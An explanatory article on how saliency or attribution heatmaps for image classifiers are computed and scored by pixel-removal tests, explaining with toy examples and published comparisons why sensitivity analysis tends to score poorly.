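# How explanation heatmaps are scored, and why sensitivity analysis scores poorly

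## What is an explanation heatmap, and what does sensitivity analysis compute?

An explanation heatmap is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, that rates how much each pixel mattered to one output of an image classifier. Researchers usually display the numbers as colours over the image, and many call the result a saliency map or an attribution map. A classifier returns a label such as "rooster" without giving a reason, but a heatmap can show that the decision rested on the bird's red comb and wattle, an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017).

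Dozens of methods produce such arrays, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Anyone relying on a heatmap therefore needs a way to judge its quality. Sensitivity analysis rates a pixel by how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in it. It is among the oldest and least computationally demanding methods, and it has scored poorly in many of the comparisons.

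### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three (red, green and blue) if the picture is in colour. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a class score for each class it can recognise. The class score can be either a logit or a probability. The logit is the raw output and can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. For example, if there are only two classes, with logits of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

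It matters whether a heatmap explains a class's logit or its probability, because a drop in another class's logit is enough to raise the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated images that maximise a class score. They also tried probabilities, and the images were less striking.

Between the pixels and the logits sit layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. That last operation has the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". A made-up network with two grey pixels, A = 3 and B = 1, and three such units is enough to show what nearly every method below does:

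$$h_1=\max(0,\,2A-B)=5 \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,A+B)=4 \qquad h_3=\max(0,\,B-A)=0$$

$$\text{logit}=2h_1-2h_2+h_3=10-8+0=2$$

### One derivative for every pixel

Raising pixel A from 3 to 3.01 raises the logit from 2 to 2.02, which is twice the change in the pixel, so the partial derivative of the logit with respect to A is 2. Raising B from 1 to 1.01 instead lowers the logit from 2 to 1.96, so the partial derivative with respect to B is −4. "Partial" means that everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives, here (2, −4). It holds for small changes but may not hold for larger ones. For example, if B rises above 3, the third unit switches on and the partial derivatives change.

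Nudging pixels one at a time is impractical for a real image. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and each would need its own run of the network. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one backward pass. It starts with the derivative of the logit with respect to each unit's output, which is 2, −2 and 1 for the three units in the toy network. The first two units were active, so the ReLU leaves their derivatives unchanged. The third put out zero, so its derivative becomes zero. Backpropagation then multiplies each unit's derivative by the weights connecting that unit to the pixels, and adds up the results for each pixel. Pixel A gets 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 2, and pixel B gets (−1) × 2 + 1 × (−2) = −4, the same values we got by nudging.

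### Sensitivity analysis and its origins

Sensitivity analysis takes these derivatives and throws away the sign. For a grey image with class score S, the heatmap value of pixel p is

$$R_p=\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

and the pixels with the largest values count as the most important.

The general idea is much older than neural network heatmaps. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010) cites precedents in statistics, where analysts measure how far an estimate moves when they drop one data point, and in expert systems, whose builders explained a conclusion by leaving out pieces of evidence. The paper proposes explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability at that input, which it calls an explanation vector. A positive entry in the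 vector means that raising the feature raises the probability, and the entry's absolute value gives the strength of the influence.

In one demonstration, Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished handwritten twos from eights in 16-by-16-pixel images. The explanation vector for a two often traced the missing strokes that would turn it into an eight. Another demonstration used a model that took counts of 142 molecular fragments and predicted whether a chemical causes mutations. They ranked the fragments by their average signed gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten fragments that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five that counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. If they had ranked the fragments by the size of the gradient and ignored its sign, the harmful and protective fragments would probably both have ranked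 near the top.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the use of gradients to large image classifiers, with a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so they reasoned that the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score. They took a large derivative to mean that the pixel needs to change least to affect the score most, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

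They expected that last step to hold but did not derive it. They used the heatmaps to cut out objects and entered the resulting boxes in a localisation contest, where the method erred on 46.4% of test images. The winner, which was trained with location labels, erred on 29.9%. This was a respectable result for a network trained without such labels, but it showed only that the large derivatives lie roughly where the object is. Even in the linear case they started from, a large derivative does not imply a large contribution, because a pixel with a large weight adds nothing to the sum if its value is zero.

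In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, but the heatmap needs one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used that version and also the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Others use the sum of the squares without the root, which gives the same ranking as the norm. The maximum and the norm can rank pixels differently. For example, a pixel with derivatives (3, 0, 0) ranks above one with (2, 2, 2) by the maximum, 3 to 2, but below it by the norm, 3 to about 3.46. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus in the literature, tried ten ways of pooling the channels, and reported the best result for each method.

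### Size and sign give different rankings

In the toy network, the derivatives are 2 for A and −4 for B. Sensitivity analysis ranks B first because it ignores the sign, and 4 is larger than 2. A ranking by signed gradient puts A first. Likewise, in an image with thousands of pixels, sensitivity analysis puts the pixels with strongly negative derivatives at the top, while a signed ranking puts them at the bottom, below all the pixels to which the classifier hardly reacts.

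Whether the gradient's sign is worth keeping depends on the images. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. A white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, because brightening it makes it stand out more, and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. In photographs, the sign therefore mostly reflects whether an object is lighter or darker than its surroundings, and taking absolute values gave clearer heatmaps in the paper. In the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient indicates support for the class.

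The literature uses the same names for the signed gradient and its magnitude. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a saliency map as the magnitude of the gradient. *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?* (2025), a study of blood-vessel images, uses "saliency" for the signed gradient and interprets negative values as pushes towards "background". *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) writes the gradient heatmap with absolute value bars, while *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) writes it without them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the signed formula but takes absolute values before drawing the heatmaps, so the formula alone would mislead a reader.

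A gradient heatmap's score can depend on whether the derivative keeps its sign, so a report that "the gradient" failed a test is incomplete unless it specifies which version was used. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used the signed derivative as their gradient heatmap, and it did worse than a random ranking of pixels. When they squared the same values before ranking, the heatmap did slightly better than random.

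### The methods it competes with

Several rivals set out to measure a pixel's contribution, meaning the part of the class score that belongs to that pixel relative to some stated reference, such as a black image. Gradient times input is the simplest of them. It multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

For the toy network this gives 3 × 2 = 6 for A and 1 × (−4) = −4 for B, which add up to the logit of 2. In a network with constant terms, the sum usually differs from the logit. Smilkov and colleagues noted that where black has the value 0, the multiplication always gives a black ball on a white background a score of 0, however much the classifier depends on the ball.

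Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, starts from a reference image x′, often black, and fades it into the real image x along a straight line. The method collects the gradient at every point on the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each pixel travelled:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

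The values add up to the image's score minus the reference's score, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over a few steps replaces the integral; Hooker and colleagues used 25. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares a version that ignores the gradient's sign when it weights the pixels with one that restores the sign. The version without the sign did better on a test that deletes pixels, by a factor of up to 2.1. The version with the sign did better on two of three measures of how well the heatmap locates the object.

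Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, needs no derivatives at all. It takes the class score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit j divides whatever relevance it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each of them fed forward. If input i has activation a and the connection has weight w, it fed forward z = aw, and its relevance is

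$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

In the toy network, the logit of 2 is the sum of 10 from the first unit and −8 from the second. The first unit had the value 5, made up of 6 from pixel A and −1 from pixel B. So A receives 6/5 of 10, which is 12, and B receives −1/5 of 10, which is −2. The second unit had the value 4, made up of 3 from A and 1 from B, so A receives 3/4 of −8, which is −6, and B receives 1/4 of −8, which is −2. In total, A has 6 and B has −4. These add up to the original 2 because the rule only divides relevance up, so each layer has the same total as the one above it. This property is called conservation. The division becomes unstable when the inputs to a unit nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. Users of LRP either add a small constant to the denominator, which means conservation is no longer exact, or treat the positive and negative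 parts separately, with a weight for each.

These three methods agree exactly on the toy network. Sarpong and Commey list the match between gradient times input and this form of LRP as a known result for ReLU networks without constant terms. Most real networks have constant terms, and LRP users often choose other sharing rules, so the heatmaps differ in practice.

Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation change the backward pass instead. Deconvolution comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the ordinary gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. There, the gradient blocks the backward signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass. Deconvolution blocks the signal if it is negative, whether or not the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation blocks it in either case. In the toy network, the backward signals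 at the three units are 2, −2 and 1. Deconvolution lets the first and third through, which gives A a value of 3 and B a value of −1. Guided Backpropagation lets only the first through, which gives values of 4 and −2. Both pairs add up to the logit of 2, but only by coincidence. If pixel A were 4 instead of 3, the logit would be 4, and all four values would stay the same. Both methods discard negative evidence, and nothing in their rules makes the total match the score. Samek and colleagues concluded that no explicit formula relates deconvolution values to the class score.

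Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. Image classifiers of the convolutional type contain feature maps, small grids on which each cell records how strongly some pattern is present in that part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, averages the gradient of the class score over each map to get one weight per map, adds the maps together with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

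$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A with the index k is the k-th feature map, and Z is the number of cells in it. The result is a small, blurry heatmap that software enlarges to the size of the image. Grad-CAM can't be applied to the toy network because that network has no feature maps.

The remaining three methods repeat a calculation on noisy copies of the image, because heatmaps of raw gradients look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the average:

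$$R_i=\frac1n\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S(x+\text{noise}_m)}{\partial x_i}$$

Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. SmoothGrad gives the pixel 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both give it 9. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are nearly equal whenever the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel.

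Papers also use these names inconsistently. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average, which would give that same pixel 0. Sarpong and Commey put absolute values inside SmoothGrad's average, unlike the original, and point out that only the signed average is the true gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

The values below are for the toy network, with black (zero) as the reference image and noise too weak to switch any unit on or off.

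| Method | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 2 | −4 | A |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2 | 4 | B |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 | A |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −4 | A |
| LRP | 6 | −4 | A |
| Deconvolution | 3 | −1 | A |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | −2 | A |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | −4 | A |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 4 | 16 | B |
| VarGrad | 0 | 0 | tie |

The table shows that sensitivity analysis can disagree with almost all the other methods even when the arithmetic is correct, because it counts a strong negative reaction as importance. The example has only two pixels, so it proves nothing about photographs.

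### Looking right and being right

A heatmap can look good and still misdescribe the classifier. Samek and colleagues illustrated this with three heatmaps of a handwritten 3. One was random, and another highlighted the whole digit. Most people would accept the second, but it does not explain the decision, because the highlighted pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The third highlighted the areas that distinguish a 3 from other digits, which are the horizontal bar in the middle and the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke.

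The two qualities are usually called plausibility, which is how sensible a heatmap looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model uses. A heatmap can have one without the other. If a classifier has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap marks the water and looks like a mistake. Guided Backpropagation has the opposite problem. Smilkov and colleagues found its heatmaps the sharpest of those they compared on some images. But Sarpong and Commey report an experiment in which its heatmaps looked much the same after the experimenters replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so the heatmaps can't show much about the model.

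Judging heatmaps by eye was nevertheless normal practice for years. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledged that they had no ground truth, inspected 200 images and asked whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. The highlighter version of the 3 would do very well by that standard.

Researchers have since built two kinds of test that don't rely on people judging heatmaps by eye. A removal test replaces the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how far the class score or the accuracy falls. A comparison with a known answer uses images for which the experimenter knows, or assumes, which pixels the right answer depends on, and measures how much of the heatmap lies on those pixels.

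## How does removing pixels turn a heatmap into a score?

If a heatmap has found the pixels that a decision depends on, destroying them should undo the decision faster than destroying other pixels. Bach and colleagues tested this idea with a method called pixel flipping, in the same paper that introduced LRP. They rescaled the MNIST digits so that white pixels were −1 and black pixels were 1. To remove a pixel, they multiplied its value by −1, which swaps black and white.

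They computed an LRP heatmap for the correct class of each digit, flipped the pixels with the highest positive values first, and averaged the network's predictions over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. The prediction for the correct class fell sharply. It fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose heatmap values were closest to zero, which showed that the heatmap had identified the pixels that mattered to this network.

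Flipping pixels can also add strokes to a digit. Some of the highest heatmap values for a 3 lie on blank paper, and flipping those pixels draws the strokes that turn it into an 8. The prediction for "3" then falls partly because evidence for another digit has appeared. Bach and colleagues also used this effect deliberately. To turn a 3 into an 8, they computed its heatmap for the class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels first. Partway through the flipping, the network classified the digit as an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well because the flipped pixels formed a blob rather than a clean loop.

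Multiplying pixel values by −1 works well for MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to fully black or fully white. A mid-grey pixel has the value 0 on this scale, so multiplying it by −1 changes nothing. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so they need another way of removing information. Bach and colleagues expected this to be awkward because a grey box may hide a flower, but it won't hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

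### From digits to photographs

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs. They removed small regions instead of single pixels, and they allowed any operation that destroys the information in a region. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the heatmap for the intact image, divide the image into regions, and rank the regions by their heatmap values, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the class score.
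3. Replace the pixels in the highest-ranked region that is still intact.
4. Run the model on the altered image and record the class score again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of removals, leaving the earlier regions replaced.
6. Do the same for many images and average the results.

In symbols, if r₁ is the top-ranked region, r₂ the next, and g the operation that replaces a region, then

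$$x^{(0)}=x,\qquad x^{(k)}=g\big(x^{(k-1)},\,r_k\big)$$

The damage accumulates, so the fifth altered image has five regions missing. The ranking, however, comes from the intact image and stays fixed throughout.

Samek and colleagues removed pixels in squares of 9 by 9, each covering 0.157% of the image, by replacing them with random values. They removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times with new random values to average out their effect. With 5,040 images per data set, each ranking took about five million runs of the network. Removing the same area one pixel at a time would have taken 81 times as many.

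### The area over the perturbation curve

The procedure gives a curve of the class score against the number of removals, and a good heatmap should make the curve drop early. Samek and colleagues condensed the curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). With L removals and class score f, it is

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)\right\rangle$$

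where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Each term is the total fall in the score so far, so a region that does its damage early counts in every later term as well.

For example, suppose an image has a logit of 10 for its class, and two heatmaps each get three removals.

| Removals | Logit, map A | Fall, map A | Logit, map B | Fall, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
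| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Sum | | 23 | | 11 |
| AOPC (sum ÷ 4) | | 5.75 | | 2.75 |

After three removals the two logits are almost the same, 1 and 2. Map A gets about twice the AOPC because a decisive region is its first removal, whereas map B's first decisive region is its third removal. The sum includes the intact image, whose fall is always zero, so for three removals we divide by four. Dividing by three would give 7.67 and 3.67 and leave the maps in the same order.

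An AOPC of 2.75 means little on its own, because removing almost any part of an image lowers the logit somewhat. If a random order gave logits of 10, 8, 7 and 5, its AOPC would be 2.5. Map B would then score only 0.25 above the random order, and map A 3.25 above it. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted each method's AOPC relative to that of a random ranking.

### Removing from the other end, and putting pixels back

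The procedure above removes the most relevant regions first. An experimenter can also remove the least relevant regions first, and a good heatmap then keeps the class score high for as long as possible. *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization* (2018) used a simple version of this test, turning low-scoring pixels grey in 200 images and counting the images in which the model's classification changed. Fewer changes meant a better heatmap.

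Removing the most relevant regions first favours heatmaps that find all the evidence for a class, including duplicates, while removing the least relevant regions first favours heatmaps that find enough evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the class "dog", and a heatmap ranks one dog at the top and the other at the bottom. If the experimenter removes the most relevant regions first, the heatmap does badly, because the bottom-ranked dog keeps the class score high almost to the end. In the reverse order it does well, because the top-ranked dog keeps the score high after the other is gone. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that Integrated Gradients came first among ten methods when they removed the most relevant pixels first, and last when they reversed the order.

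In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) paired a deletion test with an insertion test, and many later papers report both. Deletion sets pixels to a constant value, most relevant first, until none of the image remains. The score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. The score is again the area under the curve, but higher is better. The paper's supplementary material gives algorithms for both tests, which change a fixed number of pixels at each step.

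Suppose an image has three regions. Deleting them one at a time lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0, and inserting them one at a time raises it from 0.1 to 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of about 0.28 and an insertion score of about 0.67.

Insertion is close to removal from the bottom. Restoring the top ten regions of a blurred image gives the same image as blurring everything except the top ten regions of the original. If both tests used the same replacement value, they would go through the same images in opposite directions. Petsiuk and colleagues chose different replacement values for deletion and insertion. They used blur for insertion because restored pixels on a plain canvas have sharp edges, and an oval patch might look to the classifier like a balloon. They didn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier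 can fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats deletion, insertion and several similar tests as variations on pixel flipping. All of them use only the ranking, so doubling every value in a heatmap, or making the top region a thousand times as important as the second, would not change any of the scores.

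### Tests that use the values themselves

A heatmap that claims to show contributions makes a stronger promise than a ranking does. If pixel A has a contribution of 6, then removing it should lower the class score by 6. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, made this promise precise with a property they named Sensitivity-n. A heatmap satisfies it if, for every set of n pixels, the heatmap values in the set add up to the fall in the class score when those pixels become zero:

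$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f\big(x_{S=0}\big)\qquad\text{for every set }S\text{ of }n\text{ pixels}$$

When n is the total number of pixels, this is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients with a black reference image.

The toy network from the previous section, with pixels A = 3 and B = 1 and a logit of 2, shows how hard the property is to satisfy. Gradient times input gave A a value of 6 and B a value of −4. Setting both pixels to zero lowers the logit by 2, to 0, which matches the sum of the two values. Setting only B to zero raises the logit by 4, to 6, which matches B's value. But setting only A to zero lowers the logit by 3, to −1, instead of by 6, because one unit switches off and another switches on. The heatmap therefore satisfies Sensitivity-2 but not Sensitivity-1. No other heatmap could satisfy both, because Sensitivity-1 requires the values 3 and −4, which add up to −1,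 while Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 2. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the five methods they compared satisfy the property for every n only if the model behaves linearly.

They therefore measured how close each method came. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n pixels from an image, set those pixels to zero, and computed the correlation between the sum of their heatmap values and the fall in the class score. They varied n from one pixel to about 80% of the image and averaged the results over a thousand samples per data set. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes a similar test, faithfulness correlation, which also compares sums over random subsets with changes in the output. Ancona and colleagues left sensitivity analysis out of their comparison because such tests need values that can be negative.

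Wu and colleagues wanted a test that used the size of the values but did not pile one removal on another. In a cumulative test, the bottom tenth of the pixels disappears only after the other nine tenths have gone, so its own effect is impossible to see. Their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) sorts the pixels by heatmap value and cuts them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, restores the rest of the image, and records the fall in the probability of the predicted class. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher heatmap total also caused at least as large a fall, the difference between the two totals counts as a plus, and otherwise as a minus. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, write the result compactly:

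$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}|w_{ij}|},\qquad w_{ij}=\pm\big(s(G_i)-s(G_j)\big)$$

Here s(G) is the group's total heatmap value, and F runs from −1 to 1. Suppose three groups have totals of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The heatmap correctly ranks the first group above the other two, which contributes +3 and +5, but wrongly ranks the second above the third, which contributes −2. These contributions sum to 6 and their absolute values sum to 10, so F is 0.6. If the totals were 6, 5 and 1, the ranking and the AOPC would be the same, but F would drop to 0.2 because the totals of the wrongly ranked pair would differ by 4 instead of 2.

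A random heatmap has an expected SaCo of zero, which makes the scale easier to read than AOPC's. The method also works on models that don't predict classes. Chen and Nordling applied it to a model that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face, and measured how much the predicted waveform changed. But SaCo can miss evidence that is duplicated. If the two dogs fall into different groups, removing either one leaves the other, so neither group appears to matter. The score also depends on the number of groups, K. One method's score fell from 0.57 with five groups to 0.29 with twenty.

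### The experimenter's choices

Two laboratories can run "the" removal test on the same heatmaps and get different numbers, because the procedure leaves a good deal open.

The size of the removed regions affects what the test can detect. Changing a single pixel rarely matters much, but changing scattered pixels independently can alter a classifier's output disproportionately, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues avoided it when they made their own heatmaps. Larger regions lessen this problem and take less computing time, but the score then doesn't reflect fine detail in the heatmap.

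Which heatmap scores better can depend on how many pixels are removed. On one handwritten digit, Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with a heatmap made by blanking one pixel at a time. Removing pixels in the order given by the second heatmap lowered the model's output more at first, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. Removing a large share of the pixels creates a different problem. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the probability of the correct bird species had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that, even for a random heatmap. By then the images were off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, and its output may have collapsed for that reason alone.

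Removed pixels can be replaced with black, the mean colour, noise or blur, among others. Samek and colleagues chose uniform noise because they considered a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) ran their test with the mean colour and again with blur, and their method's lead depended on which they used.

The test can record either the logit or the probability, and the two can give different results. Suppose a rival class has a logit of 5. If a removal lowers the logit of the class under test from 10 to 8, its probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. The same drop of 2, from 6 to 4, lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. When the model is very confident about an image, the first removals therefore add little to a probability-based score. Some experimenters record decisions instead of scores. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach,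 Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reported the area above the curve together with the share of runs in which the prediction changed sign.

The experimenter must also choose which class's score to track. Samek and colleagues tracked the predicted class, which requires no labels, while Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, tracked the true class. The choice matters only when the model is wrong. Tracking the predicted class then lets the experimenter examine the mistake, whereas the true class's score may start too low to fall much.

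Whoever computes the score must also choose whether to rank pixels by signed heatmap value, which puts negative values at the bottom, or by absolute value, which puts large negative values near the top. For the toy network's gradient, ranking by absolute value puts pixel B first, and replacing B with black gives an AOPC of −2 after one removal because the logit rises. Ranking by signed value puts pixel A first, and replacing A gives an AOPC of 1.5.

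Finally, the test needs a random control, run on the same images with the same settings, because removing random pixels does more harm in some image collections than in others. Samek and colleagues found that heatmaps beat random rankings by much less on two collections of scenes than on ImageNet, which consists mostly of object photographs. They attributed this to clutter, since a busy scene has evidence almost everywhere and even a random square is likely to contain some. In Wu and colleagues' cumulative tests, random heatmaps even outscored some published methods.

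## How has sensitivity analysis done in removal tests?

Samek and colleagues developed the AOPC procedure in 2015 to compare three heatmap methods: sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and LRP. Sensitivity analysis came last on all three image collections, and on one of them it did worse than a random ranking. Its results since then have been more mixed, both on text and on newer kinds of network.

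### The 2015 comparison

The tests used two classifiers that other researchers had trained and released. Both had the same design, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The first had learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and was tested on 5,040 images from ILSVRC2012, the dataset for the 2012 ImageNet contest. The second had learned 205 categories of place from about 2.4 million photographs in the MIT Places collection. It was tested on 5,040 images from that collection's test set and 5,040 from SUN397, another collection of scenes, using only SUN397 images whose labels the classifier knew.

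Samek and colleagues removed pixels as described in the previous section, replacing 100 small squares (15.7% of each image) with random noise. They tested two versions each of sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, one combining the colour channels by their maximum and the other by their norm. They also tested three versions of LRP. Two added a constant to the denominator (0.01 or 100), and the third treated positive and negative parts separately, with weights of 2 and −1. They took these settings from the original LRP paper and didn't tune them.

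LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random control. The LRP versions with the added constant did slightly better than the one with separate weights. Repeating the test with dropout, a training technique that disables units at random, did not change the order of the methods.

On SUN397, removing squares in random order lowered the class score more than removing them in the order given by the sensitivity analysis heatmap. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, sensitivity analysis did clearly better than random order at first.

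Samek and colleagues attributed the difference to the training data. The classifier was trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 images lie outside the region where training shaped its output. A derivative describes how the output varies right around one image, and outside that region this variation may be close to arbitrary. They thought LRP and deconvolution suffered less because these methods depend less on such local detail.

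This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the result. A direct check would be to train a classifier on SUN397 and see whether sensitivity analysis scores better. They didn't do this because they deliberately left both classifiers as released. The noise-filled squares also make every image less like the training data, whichever collection it comes from. A later section covers this problem.

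The score also depends on how good the classifier is. Samek and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and measured its accuracy and the AOPC of its heatmaps at different stages of training. The two were correlated. AOPC values from different networks can't be used to rank heatmap methods, because a higher value may only mean a better-trained network.

### File size as a second measure

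Samek and colleagues added a measure that doesn't involve the classifier at all. They argued that a good heatmap highlights the relevant regions and nothing else, so it should be simple, and a simple picture compresses well. PNG and JPEG files store smooth or empty areas in few bytes, while random speckle takes many. They saved every heatmap in both formats and compared the average sizes, in kilobytes:

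| Images | Format | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | PNG | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| ILSVRC2012 | PNG | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| MIT Places | PNG | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| SUN397 | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| ILSVRC2012 | JPEG | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| MIT Places | JPEG | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order is the same as in the removal test. A third measure, image entropy, also rated the LRP heatmaps as the simplest.

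The agreement is only weak confirmation, because file size is weak evidence of faithfulness. A blank heatmap would give the smallest file. And if a classifier did rely on scattered pixels, a faithful heatmap would be speckled and so give a larger file.

The two measures disagreed in a later experiment by largely the same group. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compared LRP with Integrated Gradients and with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. On the VGG-16 network, the heatmaps' JPEG files averaged 698 bytes for occlusion, 1,828 for LRP and 5,795 for Integrated Gradients. Occlusion had the smallest files because its heatmaps are coarse. Integrated Gradients had the largest, yet removing pixels in the order it gave made the class score fall fastest at first. By then the group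 was using file size to measure how easily a person can read a heatmap, which is a more sensible use for it.

### Did the test favour LRP?

The five people who wrote the 2015 comparison were among the six who had introduced LRP, and they had also designed the test that LRP won. They argued that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage because the two rest on independent principles. The removal test assumes that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, while LRP is built on conservation, the rule that the heatmap values add up to the class score.

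This is correct, but AOPC depends only on the order of the regions, and conservation alone doesn't put them in the right order. If a class score of 10 were divided at random among the regions of an image, the resulting heatmap would obey conservation, but its ranking would be random, so on average it would do no better than the random control.

They also argued that the setup put LRP at a slight disadvantage. LRP was designed for two-class classifiers, where a score of zero means complete uncertainty. With many classes, complete uncertainty probably corresponds to some positive score, so LRP distributes more relevance than the real evidence justifies. This argument is weaker because LRP divides relevance proportionally, so starting from a smaller total would shrink every heatmap value by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking could have changed only if the classifier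 had been trained differently.

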